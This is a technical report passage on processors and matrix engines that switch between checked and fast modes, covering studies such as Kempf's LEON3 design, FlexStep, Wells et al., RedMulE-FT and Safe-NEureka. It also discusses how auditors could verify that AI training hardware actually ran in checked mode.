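Rogenmoser and colleagues put the threshold at 60,000 cycles for a threefold speed-up. The formula gives a saving of 60,000 × (1 − 1/3) = 40,000 cycles, which is the cost of one reboot. Their threshold therefore leaves out the return journey. If the cluster has to reboot again to resume checking, R is 80,000 and the threshold doubles to 120,000 cycles. Their three test programs happen to fall on different sides of these lines:

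| Program | Cycles in trios | Cycles on separate cores | Cycles saved | Enough to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 by 24 matrix product | 57,489 | 19,432 | 38,057 | Not quite one reboot |
| Two-dimensional convolution | 100,938 | 36,379 | 64,559 | One reboot |
| 32 by 32 matrix product | 135,908 | 51,668 | 84,240 | Two reboots |

The first row is borderline because 40,000 cycles is an upper limit for the reboot. The later 12-core cluster needs no reboot. Its round trip from trios without backup hardware takes 393 cycles, which lowers the threshold to about 600 cycles.

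This rule suits a satellite, where checking is the normal state and the operator leaves it to save time. A trainer would more likely start in fast mode and enter comparison mode to check something, which never saves time. The useful comparison is then between the time switching takes and the time checking adds. On the six-core cluster, a section of 40,000 fast-mode cycles would take 120,000 cycles in trios. The checking adds 80,000 cycles, and the two reboots add at most another 80,000. With longer checked sections, the reboots would take a smaller share of the total time.

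### Sharing state instead of copying it

A switch can take a few cycles if the helper core uses the main core's state. Kempf (2025) built this into the LEON3, an open-source processor core, in *An Adaptive Multi-Core Architecture for Runtime-Configurable Redundancy in Mixed-Criticality Systems*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). The main core keeps running its own program, and the helper suspends its program to run the main core's.

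The design adds a pipeline stage, the commit stage, which compares the two cores' results before they can reach memory or the registers. When a request to change modes arrives, both cores cancel every instruction that has not yet passed this stage and finish the ones that have. The helper saves its status registers and its place in its own program. It then copies the main core's status and position, and both cores fetch the same instruction. The helper now reads the main core's general registers and data cache, while its own general registers stay unchanged. The switch doesn't copy any general registers, so it can't leave one out of date.

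On a prototype in reprogrammable hardware, the switch took between 2 and 10 cycles, averaging 3.8. Most of the variation comes from instructions that have passed the commit stage but still need to access memory. The switch takes as long as the slower of the two cores needs to finish. When the cores switch back, the main core continues without delay, while the helper flushes its pipeline and resumes its suspended program.

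Kempf measured these times with a safeguard against deadlock turned off. If the helper's suspended program holds a lock on data that the main core's program needs, neither can continue. Software can prevent this by setting a bit that blocks the switch until switching is safe. The length of the wait depends on the program, so a real system could take far longer than ten cycles to switch.

The extra pipeline stage also slowed five test programs by 1.46% to 5.28% compared with the original processor, whether or not anything was being checked. Kempf describes a variant that avoids this by bypassing the stage in fast mode. The modified core also needs 7% more logic and 27% more registers. A 160-microsecond reboot takes time only when the mode changes, so a machine that switched fewer than about 90 times a second would lose less time to reboots than to the smallest slowdown, 1.46%. The comparison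 is rough because the processors differ, but very fast switching seems worthwhile only for programs that switch often.

Because the cores share state, the comparison also doesn't cover the main core's registers, so Kempf relies on error-correcting codes to protect them. In his tests with injected faults, a pair of cores with a permanent defect kept failing and hung. To address this, the hardware can count faults and bring in a third core once the count exceeds a set limit.

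Kempf's other design, adaptive cache checkpointing, works on longer stretches of a program. The hardware saves cache-level checkpoints and returns to the last one when it detects a fault. Copying the processor's state would leave the cores idle, so Kempf transfers it during gaps in normal execution.

### A checker that runs behind

The cores don't have to run at the same time if the main core keeps a record of its work. In *FlexStep* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the hardware divides the main core's program into segments of up to 5,000 instructions. It saves the registers at the start and end of each segment and logs every memory access in between. A second core can later load the starting registers and repeat the segment, taking values from the log rather than from memory. The second core checks its own memory accesses against the log and its final registers against the saved ones.

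This removes most of the alignment work. The checker's cache can hold anything, since the checker doesn't use memory during the replay. The checker can also take different interrupts from the main core, because it counts instructions and can resume the segment afterward. It can postpone the check for a more urgent task as long as the buffer has room for the waiting log. When the buffer fills up, the main core has to pause.

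In tests on reprogrammable hardware, these pauses and saving the registers slowed the main core by 1.07% on one set of standard programs and 1.24% on another. With two checkers, the slowdown on the first set rose to 1.77%. The added circuits increased chip area by 2.21% and power consumption by 2.89%. These figures exclude the main overhead, the time of a checker core that could have done other work. Wang and colleagues also tested Nzdc, a software method that adds the checking instructions to the program itself. It slowed the two sets by about 58% and 92%, which is closer to the full overhead of doing the work twice.

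Late checking also delays the detection of errors. Wang and colleagues injected more than 100,000 errors into the data sent to the checker, which detected most of them after about 20 microseconds and some after up to 50. At the prototype's simulated 1.6 GHz, 20 microseconds is 32,000 cycles, enough time for a wrong value to reach memory and for other calculations to use it. Bosch's comparator can hold such a value back, but a system with a trailing checker needs a way to undo the damage. FlexStep also checks only application code, not the operating system. That would matter less for training than for a car, because nearly all the arithmetic in training happens in the application.

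### Thousands of accelerators at a barrier

All of these designs are small groups of processor cores, so we can only infer how they would apply to training accelerators. Accelerators combine their gradients before each weight update, so every training step ends in a barrier, which none of them can pass until all have reached it. The barrier looks like a convenient moment to change mode because the accelerators have already waited for the slowest one, little work is in progress, and they all hold the same weights after the update.

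Two accelerators checking each other would still need the same training examples and the same random-number state, since many training programs switch off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step. If their random seeds differed, two healthy chips would produce different gradients, just as a stale register can make two healthy cores disagree. The pair would probably compare finished gradients rather than results at every clock cycle, and an exact comparison would require both chips to round identically.

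Because of the barrier, checking only part of the job can also delay all of it. Suppose 10,000 accelerators need 10 seconds for a step, and one pair switches to comparison mode. To keep the weight update unchanged, the pair has to process both chips' examples, one share after the other, which takes 20 seconds. The other 9,998 accelerators finish after 10 seconds and wait, so checking one pair this way delays the job as much as checking all 5,000 pairs. The trainer would do better to spread the pair's second share over the other chips, or to switch the whole job to comparison mode for selected steps. Switching for one step in a hundred adds about 1% to the running time.

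Waiting for the slowest chip causes more delay as the number of chips grows. If each chip has a one in a thousand chance of being unusually slow to switch, a pair will be delayed in about 0.2% of switches, and a group of 10,000 in more than 99.99%. An average like Kempf's 3.8 cycles would be of little use for estimating the delay in a job of that size, because at least one unusually slow chip would hold up nearly every switch.

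A trailing checker would avoid the barrier. While the main job continued, a spare accelerator could repeat one chip's share of an earlier step, using the saved weights, examples and random-number state. Repeating 1% of the shares would take roughly 1% more accelerators. But if the check failed, the faulty gradient would already have reached every copy of the model, and the trainer would have to go back to weights saved before that step. If the model were split across several accelerators, the spare would also need a record of everything the original chip had received from its neighbours, as FlexStep's checker needs the log of memory accesses.

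## Who may order the switch, and how others learn which mode is active

The designer must decide which software may request a mode switch. If any program could turn off the comparator, a badly written one could remove the protection that others on the same machine rely on. The rest of the machine also needs a way to detect which mode is active, because a requested switch can fail or never happen.

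### Permission to change mode

In Bosch's basic design, software requests the switch by executing a special instruction or accessing a reserved address. The operating system can usually block ordinary programs from accessing the address, but the instruction needs a different safeguard.

Processors distinguish a user state, for ordinary programs, from a supervisor state, for the operating system. In a patent application published in 2010, Weiberle and colleagues tie the modes to these states, which the designer sorts into three groups. The first group always runs in fast mode and the second always runs in comparison mode. An instruction, a memory access or an outside signal can change the mode only in the third group. If the user state belongs to the first group and the supervisor state to the second, an ordinary program cannot choose its mode, and every call to the operating system triggers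 a switch.

A patent granted to Weiberle and colleagues in 2012 attaches the permission to the program instead. The operating system schedules "runtime objects", groups of software modules that run as a unit. Each object has an identifier that specifies which modes it may run in, and the operating system changes the mode to match when the object's turn comes. Some identifiers let the object run in the current mode, which avoids a switch. Others require comparison mode only during startup or during a recurring test phase, for example every 10 milliseconds.

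An identifier can also make an object alternate between modes, such as nine runs in fast mode and then one in comparison mode. With two cores, ten runs then take 11 core-runs instead of the 20 needed for constant checking. If a core develops a defect that spoils every run, the comparator finds it after at most nine unchecked runs. An error that affects a single run has only a one in ten chance of occurring in the checked run. Weiberle and colleagues accept this because many control systems can tolerate a brief error, but in training the error could persist in the weights. The worst of ByteDance's defective GPUs erred about once in a hundred million replays, so checking one replay in ten would take about a billion replays on average to detect the first error.

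The scheduler, the part of the operating system that picks the next program, can also pick the mode. A patent application published by the European Patent Office, *Method for Changing Over a System Having a Plurality of Execution Units* (2009), describes how this works when several cores call the same scheduler. If core A calls it and gets a program that needs comparison mode, the system prompts core B to call the scheduler too. The machine changes mode only if the program chosen in the last call also needs comparison mode. All the cores then run that program at the highest priority. The last call presumably decides because something more urgent may have come up while core A was waiting.

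Fixing the mode at startup, as Arm's cluster does, is the most rigid scheme. No program can change the mode during a run, though anyone who controls the startup input and can restart the machine can still change it. This would suit an auditor, because one trustworthy reading would hold until the next restart. When an identifier or a scheduler sets the mode, it may change thousands of times a second.

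### When fast work damages checked work

When programs in fast mode and comparison mode share a machine, a hardware fault during a fast-mode program can change a comparison-mode program's data, even if a permission scheme controls who may switch modes. *Mixed-Mode Multicore Reliability* (Wells, Chakraborty and Sohi, 2009) presents a 16-core server chip that runs programs in both modes at once, and reports tests of its speed in simulation. Its examples are financial software for comparison mode and media software, which can tolerate some errors, for fast mode.

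Programs use virtual addresses, which the core translates into physical memory locations. The core keeps recent translations in a small table, along with the program's permissions for each location. Suppose the media program owns page 5 of physical memory and the financial program owns page 7. In binary these are 0101 and 0111, so a single flipped bit in the media program's translation sends its data to page 7. When the financial program later reads that page, its two cores produce the same wrong answer. A flipped bit in the register that separates user from supervisor state could do even more damage, because the core would then let an ordinary program write almost anywhere.

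#### Rechecking each write

Wells and colleagues therefore check each write's permission a second time, outside the core. The operating system maintains a table with one bit for every page of physical memory, where a 1 reserves the page for programs in comparison mode. Pages hold 8 kilobytes, so a terabyte of memory needs a 16-megabyte table. A small buffer beside each core holds the parts of the table currently in use. When a core in fast mode writes to memory, the buffer looks up the physical page, and a 1 stops the write and alerts the operating system. In the example, the entry for page 7 is 1, so the write fails.

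A buffer with 128 entries covers 512 megabytes of memory and takes 8.2 kilobytes, or 1.6% of the size of the core's second-level cache. If the lookup happens at the same time as the cache access, it adds no delay. Doing the lookup first simplifies the cache controller but slows the fast program by 3% to 10%.

The recheck protects checked programs from fast ones, but not fast programs from each other. If the flipped bit had turned page 5 into page 4 (0100), and page 4 belonged to another fast program, its entry would be 0 and the write would go through. The buffer also doesn't check reads. A misdirected read can't corrupt the financial program's data, but it could reveal that data to the media program. Wells and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

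#### Rechecking the registers

Faults can also spread through registers when a core returns to comparison mode, because the switch may copy a corrupted value to the partner core. Wells and colleagues describe a way to catch some of these errors. When a pair splits up, each core saves its own copy of the privileged registers, which only the operating system should be able to change. When the pair forms again, the second core compares its saved copy with the main core's current values. A few of these registers can change legitimately in the meantime, so they are checked only for plausibility. The program's ordinary registers change all the time and there is nothing to compare them with, so errors in them still go undetected.

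#### Why the operating system always runs checked

A program in fast mode depends on the operating system to open files, allocate memory and respond to devices, and the operating system does this using records it shares across all programs. If it ran in fast mode for the media program and a fault corrupted its map of memory, the financial program could lose data or the whole machine could crash. The operating system therefore runs in comparison mode no matter which program called it. On a machine that hosts several virtual machines (simulated computers, each with its own operating system), the hypervisor, the program that manages them, also runs in comparison mode.

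Each virtual processor has a two-bit register that sets its mode, and only privileged software can write to it. The three settings are always checked, always fast, and fast except when running privileged software. Wells and colleagues study mixtures of the first and third.

With the third setting, every system call forces a switch. Entering comparison mode takes about 2,300 cycles. Leaving it takes about 10,000, mostly to clear a cache of 8,192 lines at one line per cycle, which the researchers call a pessimistic assumption. The Apache web server runs its own code for about 59,000 cycles and then operating system code for 98,000, so a round trip of 13,000 cycles adds about 8%. For the other five programs, the researchers put the overhead below 5%. Even if switching took no time, fast mode could help with only 38% of Apache's cycles, because the other 62% are in the operating system, where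 it needs two cores.

#### Where the twofold gain comes from

The headline result comes from a setup that avoids most of these switches. Two virtual machines take turns on the chip in slices of one millisecond, and one of them needs reliability. Everything inside the other runs in fast mode, including its own operating system. On a conventional machine, both would have to run in comparison mode. If each contributes one unit of work under that arrangement, and the second speeds up by a factor s when it may run fast, the whole machine gains

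```
(1 + s) / 2
```

In the simulations, s ranged from 2.4 to 3.6, so the machine as a whole did 1.7 to 2.3 times as much work. The abstract rounds this to about twofold.

The speed-up for pairs exceeds two because pairing in these simulations also slowed each program down. The cores exchanged short hashes of their results and had to wait for each other's before completing an instruction, so 16 cores in pairs did only a quarter to a third of the work of 16 separate cores, instead of the expected half. The inventors of this pairing method had reported a slowdown of just 5% to 10% per program, and Wells and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the stricter memory ordering in their own simulated chip. If pairing took up a second core but didn't slow the program, s would be 2 and the whole machine would gain 50%. Wells and colleagues evaluated only speed and didn't inject faults to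 find out how many the extra checks would catch.

Boehl, Sauler and colleagues (2012), in *Method and device for monitoring functions of a computer system*, divide a single application in a similar way. A monitoring function runs in comparison mode, while the function it monitors can run in fast mode. The monitor might run part of the main calculation on standard inputs and compare the answer with a stored one. If a core fault disrupted the monitor, the two cores' results would differ. In training, the large matrix products could run in fast mode while a much smaller calculation that checks them runs in comparison mode.

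### How the machine reports its mode

A program meant to run in comparison mode may be running in another mode, so Bosch's engineers have the switching unit output the current mode as a signal that other components can read. Weiberle, Mueller and colleagues (2009), in *Method and device for generating a signal in a computer system*, suggest protecting this signal with a second wire, like the comparator's fault signal, or with check bits. The operating system can compare the signal with its own record of the mode. A memory protection unit or a peripheral device can allow certain accesses only in certain modes. In a car, the electronics of an actuator (a part that moves something, such as a brake) can receive the mode signal with each command and reject commands that arrive in the wrong mode.

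Some of the proposed checks monitor when and for how long the processor uses each mode. A watchdog is a counter that counts down and raises an alarm at zero unless the processor resets it first. In Bosch's version, the reset works only when the mode signal indicates comparison mode, so a processor that stays in fast mode too long sets off the alarm. A separate chip can apply more detailed rules, for example that the processor must enter a given mode at least every 1,000 microseconds, or must spend less than 70% of its time in one mode and less than 50% in another.

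The most thorough check is a question-and-answer exchange with an external unit, which sends the processor a computing task with a deadline. The unit either stores the right answer or computes it independently, and it monitors the mode signal while it waits for the processor's response. Weiberle and colleagues recommend tasks that the processor can answer only by entering particular modes, so that a correct answer and the right sequence of modes together show that the switching works. Checking only the answers would miss a broken switch, because healthy cores give correct answers in either mode.

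Intel's *Nios V Processor* (2025), a guide to running a small processor core in lockstep, documents a simpler form of reporting. The comparator has a normal setting and a silent one, which stops the comparison so that engineers can debug software. The silent setting isn't a fast mode, since it doesn't give the second core separate work. Software selects a setting by writing two bits to one register and can read the current setting from another:

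```
01   comparator working
10   comparator silent
```

The setting uses two bits, although one could distinguish two settings, so any single flipped bit produces 00 or 11, which stand for neither setting, and the error is visible. The comparator also has a four-bit input for the same purpose, with the values 0000 and 1010, which also differ in two places. Intel recommends that the system's supervisor read the setting back after each change, since writing a value to a register does not prove that the comparator acted on it.

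### In-Field Scan

Intel's In-Field Scan briefly takes a core out of normal work to test its circuits for defects. It raises the same problems of coordination and permission as systems that compare two cores running the same program.

A core in a server processor often runs two threads, separate streams of instructions that share its circuits. A thread can't continue while a test takes over those shared circuits, so the driver, the system software that operates the feature, must bring all the threads on the core to a common stopping point. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *In-Field Scan*, the driver then writes to the register that starts the scan on every thread. Normal work resumes when the tests finish or something interrupts them. According to a note in OpenBMC's *ifs.h*, a copy of one of the driver's source files, the hardware could test several cores in parallel, but the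 driver tests one at a time. After an interruption, the driver restarts the tests from where they stopped.

Intel supplies the tests in a file, with a separate version for each processor model. The driver first loads a set of hashes and then the tests, as the Linux kernel documentation explains, and status registers report whether each step succeeded. The patches that Luck, an Intel engineer, sent to the Linux developers include a step to authenticate the tests and copy them to secured memory. This presumably prevents anyone from substituting a test that always passes or that puts the circuits into a harmful state.

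The processor makes sure that the tests are genuine, but nothing comparable protects the result. The machine's administrator chooses which test file to load and when to run it. The result then appears in ordinary files on the same machine. The Linux kernel documentation's *sysfs platform intel ifs* lists these files, along with one that gives the version of the loaded tests. An administrator could deceive someone elsewhere by copying an old passing result or typing a false one.

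### What an outsider would need

In all these designs, the machine's owner controls the mode through the operating system, labels on programs or an input at startup. The reports go to other parts of the owner's machine. This is enough for a carmaker, which wants to know if its own brakes have a fault and gains nothing by deceiving itself. But an AI trainer might gain a great deal by claiming to use comparison mode while running in fast mode at twice the speed.

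The protections on the mode signal don't help against such a trainer. A second wire or a check bit exposes an accidental flip, but anybody who knows the rule can produce a valid combination. A trainer who wants a Nios V supervisor to report a working comparator only has to send 01. Bosch's external unit is harder to fool because it sets tasks, but it is on the trainer's premises and connected through the trainer's wires, so the trainer could disconnect the real mode signal and feed in a false one.

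An auditor in another country would receive only a file. Four ways of cheating with that file show what it has to contain.

The simplest way for a trainer to falsify the record of which mode was active is to make it up. To prevent this, the chip has to sign the record with a key that the trainer can't read. The signing circuit also has to take the mode directly from the switching unit, because software that supplied the mode could supply a false one. The meaning of the mode signal has to be fixed as well, whereas Bosch's application lets the owner configure it. Even an accurate signal could mislead, because one way to deactivate a comparator, as Weiberle and colleagues point out, is to ignore its fault signal, and a machine set up like that would still report comparison mode. The signed record should therefore also state whether a mismatch has any effect.

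A trainer could instead collect one genuine record in comparison mode and resend it every day. To prevent this, the auditor can send a new random number, called a nonce, with each request, and the chip includes it in the record it signs. Datacentre GPUs already do this in their attestation reports. The auditor would reject a resent record because it contains an old nonce. With a 128-bit nonce, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible numbers, too many for the trainer to prepare answers in advance.

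A fresh record still describes only one moment. The trainer could run in fast mode, switch to comparison mode when a request arrives, sign, and switch back. The chip therefore needs to count its mode switches and the cycles it spends in comparison mode. Suppose it runs at 1 GHz, or 3.6 trillion cycles an hour, and the auditor asks twice:

```
time     mode          switches   cycles in comparison mode
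12:00    comparison    41         9.0 trillion
13:00    comparison    43         9.1 trillion
```

Both records show comparison mode, but the chip left that mode and returned to it between the two records. It spent only 0.1 trillion of the 3.6 trillion cycles in comparison mode, or about 3% of the hour. The counters can be used to detect this only if nobody can roll them back. The counters in Bosch's scheme of identifiers may reset on a timer or after a set number of runs, which is harmless for scheduling but would let a trainer erase the evidence. Counters that reset at every restart would have the same weakness, so either they must keep their values when power is lost, or the record must also include a permanent count of restarts.

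Finally, the trainer could present a perfectly good record from the wrong job. One chip runs a small harmless program in comparison mode for an hour, while another does the real training in fast mode, and the trainer offers the first chip's record as evidence about the training. The signature therefore has to cover the job as well as the mode. A record that met all four requirements might look like this:

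```
record     = (mode, fault handling, counters, nonce,
              hash of program, commitment to inputs and results)
signature  = Sign(device key, record)
```

The chip would have to calculate the program's hash from the code it loads, for the same reason that it has to read the mode itself. The commitment to inputs and results could be a Merkle root over the run's data and checkpoints. If the trainer only handed the chip a finished root to sign, the signature would show when the trainer made the commitment but not that this chip had produced the results.

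The link to the job is probably the hardest of the four to build. A signature, a nonce and a few counters need little more than a small circuit beside the switching unit, but that circuit doesn't normally have access to which program a core is running or what data it uses. On a chip that changes mode with each program, a single total of checked cycles would also be ambiguous, because a trainer could raise the total with a trivial program and run the training unchecked in between. The chip would have to keep separate counts for each job.

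## Matrix engines with a checked mode

Lockstep cores do not check the multiplications in a separate matrix engine, so the engine needs its own checks. It is in one respect easier to duplicate than a core because it consists of many identical units that follow one short schedule. Each unit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Researchers have designed engines that pair up these units on request, which cuts their speed by about half. As far as public documentation shows, no datacentre GPU or TPU can do this in its matrix units.

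### How an array checks itself

Take an engine with four rows of units that multiplies a matrix X by a matrix of weights W. In fast mode, each row of units takes a different row of X and produces a different row of the result (z1 to z4). In comparison mode, adjacent rows take the same row of X:

```
                  row 1   row 2   row 3   row 4
fast mode          z1      z2      z3      z4      only pass
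comparison mode    z1      z1      z2      z2      first pass
                   z3      z3      z4      z4      second pass
```

In checked mode, two rows of the matrix engine compute the same result, and a checker compares the two copies before one goes to memory. The engine reuses its existing multipliers, so the check needs little extra area, but the work takes two passes instead of one. Both rows add the same numbers in the same order on identical circuits, so fault-free rows match to the last bit and the checker doesn't have to allow for rounding differences.

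Pairing does not protect the weights. Every row needs them, so the engine broadcasts each weight to all rows at once. If the input is 3 and the weight is 2, both rows should compute 6. If a fault turns the weight into 3 before the broadcast, both rows compute 9 and the checker finds no difference. One remedy is to send each weight with a parity bit, which makes the total number of ones even:

```
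            weight   parity bit   ones in total
sent         0010        1        2, even
received     0011        1        3, odd: error
```

Each unit checks the parity when the weight arrives. This check misses an error that flips two bits, because the parity doesn't change. Tung and colleagues found that most bit-flip errors in their simulated GPU flipped more than one bit, so parity would be a poor check on arithmetic. In this design, parity covers only the delivery of the weights, and the comparison between rows catches a difference in any number of bits.

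### RedMulE-FT

*RedMulE-FT* (Wiese, Item and colleagues, 2025) adds this kind of comparison mode to an existing open-source matrix engine. The work comes from ETH Zürich and the University of Bologna, as does the 12-core satellite cluster. The engine has 12 rows of four units and calculates in 16-bit floating point (FP16). The team laid it out for a 12-nanometre process, together with eight RISC-V cores that share its memory, at a clock speed of 500 MHz.

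Software chooses the mode by writing to a register before each task. In comparison mode, the engine reads each element of X from memory once and copies the reply for the second row. It makes the copy before decoding the error-correcting code, so a decoding fault should reach only one row of the pair. At the output, a filter drops the duplicate result so the engine writes only one copy to memory.

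Software sets the mode once per task, so a signed record of a task would need only one entry for the mode, instead of a count of checked cycles. RedMulE-FT produces no such record. It protects its settings with parity bits, but the cores calculate those bits, so whoever controls the cores can produce valid bits for either mode.

#### Protecting the control circuits

An array can multiply correctly and still produce a wrong matrix, because control circuits decide which numbers each row receives and where the results go. If a faulty controller gives both rows of a pair the same wrong inputs, their results still match. Wiese and colleagues therefore designed a fully protected version with two copies of the controller and assigned rows to them alternately. Each pair then has one row under each controller, so a fault in one controller affects only one of the two results.

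The circuits that move data in and out also have a second copy, whose data path is narrower to save area. Parity bits for the settings add at most 120 cycles per task. That is negligible for a large matrix product, but the small one tested needs only 64 cycles of multiplication in fast mode if every unit is busy.

#### One million faults

The researchers simulated three versions of the engine and injected a million faults into each, one per run of a small matrix product. The two protected versions ran in comparison mode:

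| Outcome | No protection | Data protection | Full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at the first attempt | 92.92% | 88.01% | 87.45% |
| Correct after a retry | 0% | 11.35% | 12.55% |
| Wrong result | 6.97% | 0.46% | None observed |
| Run never finished | 0.11% | 0.19% | None observed |
| Extra area | – | 2.3% | 25.2% |

Most faults did no harm even without protection, because they hit idle circuits. Functional errors, meaning wrong results or unfinished runs, fell from 7.08% to 0.65% with data protection. The remaining errors probably came from faults in the control circuits, since full protection left no errors in a million runs. The true rate with full protection could still be as high as about three per million.

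The retry rate of 12.55% is higher than the original error rate of 7.08%, so many of the alarms probably came from faults that would not have changed the result. Every run in the test had a fault, so the retry rate doesn't predict how often a working engine would retry. At the error rate ByteDance measured, retries would take almost no time.

After detecting a fault, the engine records it in a register, sends the host an interrupt and stops. The interrupt lasts two cycles so that a brief fault on the wire can't mask it. Software then repeats the whole matrix product.

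Wiese and colleagues excluded the clock and reset wiring from their tests and assumed that no second fault occurs during a retry. Real faults can also spread further than one unit. According to *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026), radiation tests on machine-learning accelerators found errors in contiguous rectangular regions of the output. Such a region could include both rows of an adjacent pair. The checker would still catch the error unless both rows had the same wrong bits, which is most likely when the fault is in something they share.

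#### What fast mode still checks

Wiese and colleagues write in their description of the design that the duplicated control circuits stay active in fast mode and that a detected fault aborts the task. In their conclusion, however, they write that fast mode does not detect errors. Both can be true if the conclusion refers to the arithmetic, which each row does only once in fast mode. In that case, a fully protected engine in fast mode would detect a controller at the wrong step in its sequence but not a wrong product from a multiplier.

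### Safe-NEureka

*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) divides an engine into two halves instead of pairing its rows. The engine is designed for satellites that run trained neural networks on board, for example to avoid collisions or discard cloudy images. Collision avoidance would use comparison mode, while image filtering can tolerate an occasional error, so it can run fast.

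The original engine is a 4 by 4 grid of processing elements. Each element calculates one output pixel across 32 channels (the separate numbers a network keeps for each pixel). Inputs have 8 bits, and weights have 2 to 8. Tedeschi and colleagues split the grid into two 4 by 2 halves. In fast mode, the halves work on different tiles (blocks of eight output pixels). In comparison mode, both halves work on the same tile, and the engine compares their outputs before storing them.

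The second half runs one cycle behind the first. Like the delay between Arm's paired cores, this guards against brief voltage dips. Wiese and colleagues describe no such delay between their rows.

A core changes the mode by writing to a configuration field while the engine is idle, and every later job runs in the new mode. The program supplies the same parameters in both modes. Switching the engine takes much less preparation than switching cores, because the engine loads new inputs for each job and its controller clears the array between phases, which leaves little old state that could cause a false alarm.

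In both modes, the controller runs as three voting copies, and error-correcting codes protect the connection to memory. Tripling the controller and adding a second address generator made that part of the engine 240% larger, but it takes up only about a tenth of the total area. The whole engine grew by 15%, from 0.235 to 0.271 square millimetres.

#### Rolling back one tile

In fast mode, each half has its own address generator, which tracks the data that half will use next. In comparison mode, one generator serves both halves, and the other holds the address of the start of the current tile. If the outputs differ, the engine returns to that address and recalculates only that tile. If they match, the saved address moves to the start of the next tile.

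Recovery time depends on the number of input channels. In the simplest kind of layer, recovery takes 90 cycles for up to 32 channels and 60 more for each additional 32. With 64 channels, it takes 150 cycles, or 0.3 microseconds at 500 MHz. One error lengthens a job by 5.86% on an 8 by 8 image but by only 0.48% on a 28 by 28 image.

Tedeschi and colleagues compared rolling back by tile with restarting the whole job in software, which is how RedMulE-FT recovers. They assumed that each fault strikes halfway through the job. Restarting halves performance at about 2,000 faults a second, while rolling back by tile does so at about a million. Fault rates in a datacentre are far below both, so restarting, the simpler method, would probably be enough for training.

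As with paired cores, neither method gets past a permanent defect, so the system would need a limit on retries. If a defect appears only occasionally, the second attempt would probably succeed, but the logged error would still be a reason to test the chip. This approach suits training because a run can return to a checkpoint. In a presentation on machine learning at Google, Jouppi says that recovery from checkpoints is acceptable if the hardware detects the errors and restarts are not too frequent.

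#### Faults that skip work

Tedeschi and colleagues injected 100,000 faults in each of several simulated scenarios. Without protection, between 6.5% and 7.6% of the faults led to a wrong result in memory. In comparison mode, this fell to between 0.20% and 0.25%, a reduction of about 96%. The engine corrected every error it detected. The researchers attribute most of the remaining failures to faults in the voting circuits or the error-correction logic.

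Wiese and colleagues injected faults only into logic circuits, while Tedeschi and colleagues also flipped bits in storage elements, and the two teams ran different calculations. The lack of observed errors in RedMulE-FT therefore does not show that it is the safer design.

In a separate test on the original engine, the researchers injected faults into the unprotected controller alone. Most of the harmful faults produced wrong results rather than leaving the engine stuck. For example, a flipped bit in a counter can end a loop early, so the engine stores an incomplete sum. To the training program, the job would appear to have finished normally. This is a good reason to leave the controller's protection on in fast mode.

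### Why the slowdown is less than twofold

Safe-NEureka loses 48% of the original engine's throughput in comparison mode and 5% in fast mode on a dense 3 by 3 convolution, a layer that combines each pixel with its neighbours. The original engine takes 20.36 microseconds, fast mode takes 21.4 and comparison mode takes 38.94, which is 1.82 times as long as fast mode.

Only the multiplication stage takes twice as long in comparison mode. Loading takes the same time in both modes because the engine's two halves share one connection to memory. In fast mode, the engine loads a separate tile into each half, one after the other. In comparison mode, it loads one tile into both halves at once but needs twice as many rounds. For the eight tiles in this test, both modes need eight loads for each group of input channels.

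At 500 MHz, the reported times correspond to about 10,700 cycles in fast mode and 19,470 in comparison mode. If storing the outputs also takes equally long in both modes, the cycles divide roughly as follows:

| Stage | Fast mode | Comparison mode |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 8,750 | 17,500 |
| Loading and storing | 1,950 | 1,950 |
| Comparing outputs | 0 | 24 |

The comparison takes three cycles per tile. Support for checking also makes loading take 41% longer than in the original engine, even in fast mode, because the engine has to set up each half separately. The slower loading accounts for most of the 5% loss in fast mode.

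If multiplication takes m cycles in fast mode and everything else takes o, the slowdown is about (2m + o)/(m + o), which approaches two when multiplication dominates. In simulations of two complete small networks, in which the surrounding cores also changed mode, comparison mode took about 1.8 times as long as fast mode on one network and 1.95 times as long on the other. In a training run, time spent waiting for memory or for gradients from other chips would count towards o, so a chip that spends a fifth of each step waiting and the rest multiplying would slow down by a factor of about 1.8.

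Comparison mode also uses almost twice the energy, 9.4 microjoules for the layer instead of 5.0. Every processing element stays busy, so the engine draws 3% more power than in fast mode, and it runs for almost twice as long. Checking all of a datacentre's matrix products this way would nearly double the electricity and machine time they need.

### From 48 units to a training chip

The tested version of RedMulE-FT has 48 multiply-add units, compared with 262,144 across the four matrix units of Ironwood, Google's 2025 TPU. RedMulE-FT peaks at 48 billion operations a second at 500 MHz. Jouppi and colleagues give Ironwood's 16-bit peak as 2,307 trillion, about 48,000 times as many.

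Wiese and colleagues expect the relative overhead of protection to be lower in larger engines, because the 25.2% comes mostly from control circuits, which take up a smaller share of a larger engine. The number format should make little difference, because the checker compares bits without interpreting them.

A larger difference is how data moves. RedMulE-FT broadcasts weights to every row, whereas a TPU's matrix unit is a systolic array, a grid in which each cell passes numbers to its neighbours on every clock cycle. A corrupted value can therefore spread from one cell to the next, and if the two cells are a pair whose results are compared, the comparison could miss the error. *FORTALESA* (Cherezova, Jutman and Jenihhin, 2025) presents a systolic array that can switch between three execution modes at run time, but it too is for running trained networks.

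RedMulE-FT is better suited to training than Safe-NEureka. The backward pass consists of matrix products that a general floating-point engine can calculate, and the original RedMulE was designed partly to train very small models. Safe-NEureka handles convolutions with 8-bit inputs and does not support computing gradients. Neither team tested a training run, so these experiments do not show how much comparison mode would improve a trained model.

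Both engines can change mode between tasks, which would let a trainer check only some of the matrix products. It might be sensible to check those that form queries and keys, since errors there caused the largest deviations in the *TrainSDC* experiments. Checking a random selection would be better for finding defective chips, because a fault can appear in any product.

### What exists outside the laboratory

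The idea of matching redundancy to the task predates current AI chips. *Massively Parallel Processor Architectures for Resource-aware Computing* (2014) proposes arrays in which a program specifies a level of fault tolerance when it requests processing elements, and the system then determines how much of the array to duplicate. This was still a research plan in 2014.

Tedeschi and colleagues review several later designs. Syed and colleagues' design has three complete accelerators that can do the same job, do different jobs or take turns sitting idle to slow their ageing. A job takes 5.21 microseconds when they work separately and 15.7 microseconds when they check each other. Aphelios has a smaller second array that repeats only the most important outputs. This adds 11% to the running time, but the second array takes up area permanently and software can't reassign it to other work. FSA and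 HyCA use spare units to redo the work of cells that have failed a self-test, so they can work around a permanent defect but can't detect a transient error.

#### Graphics processors for cars
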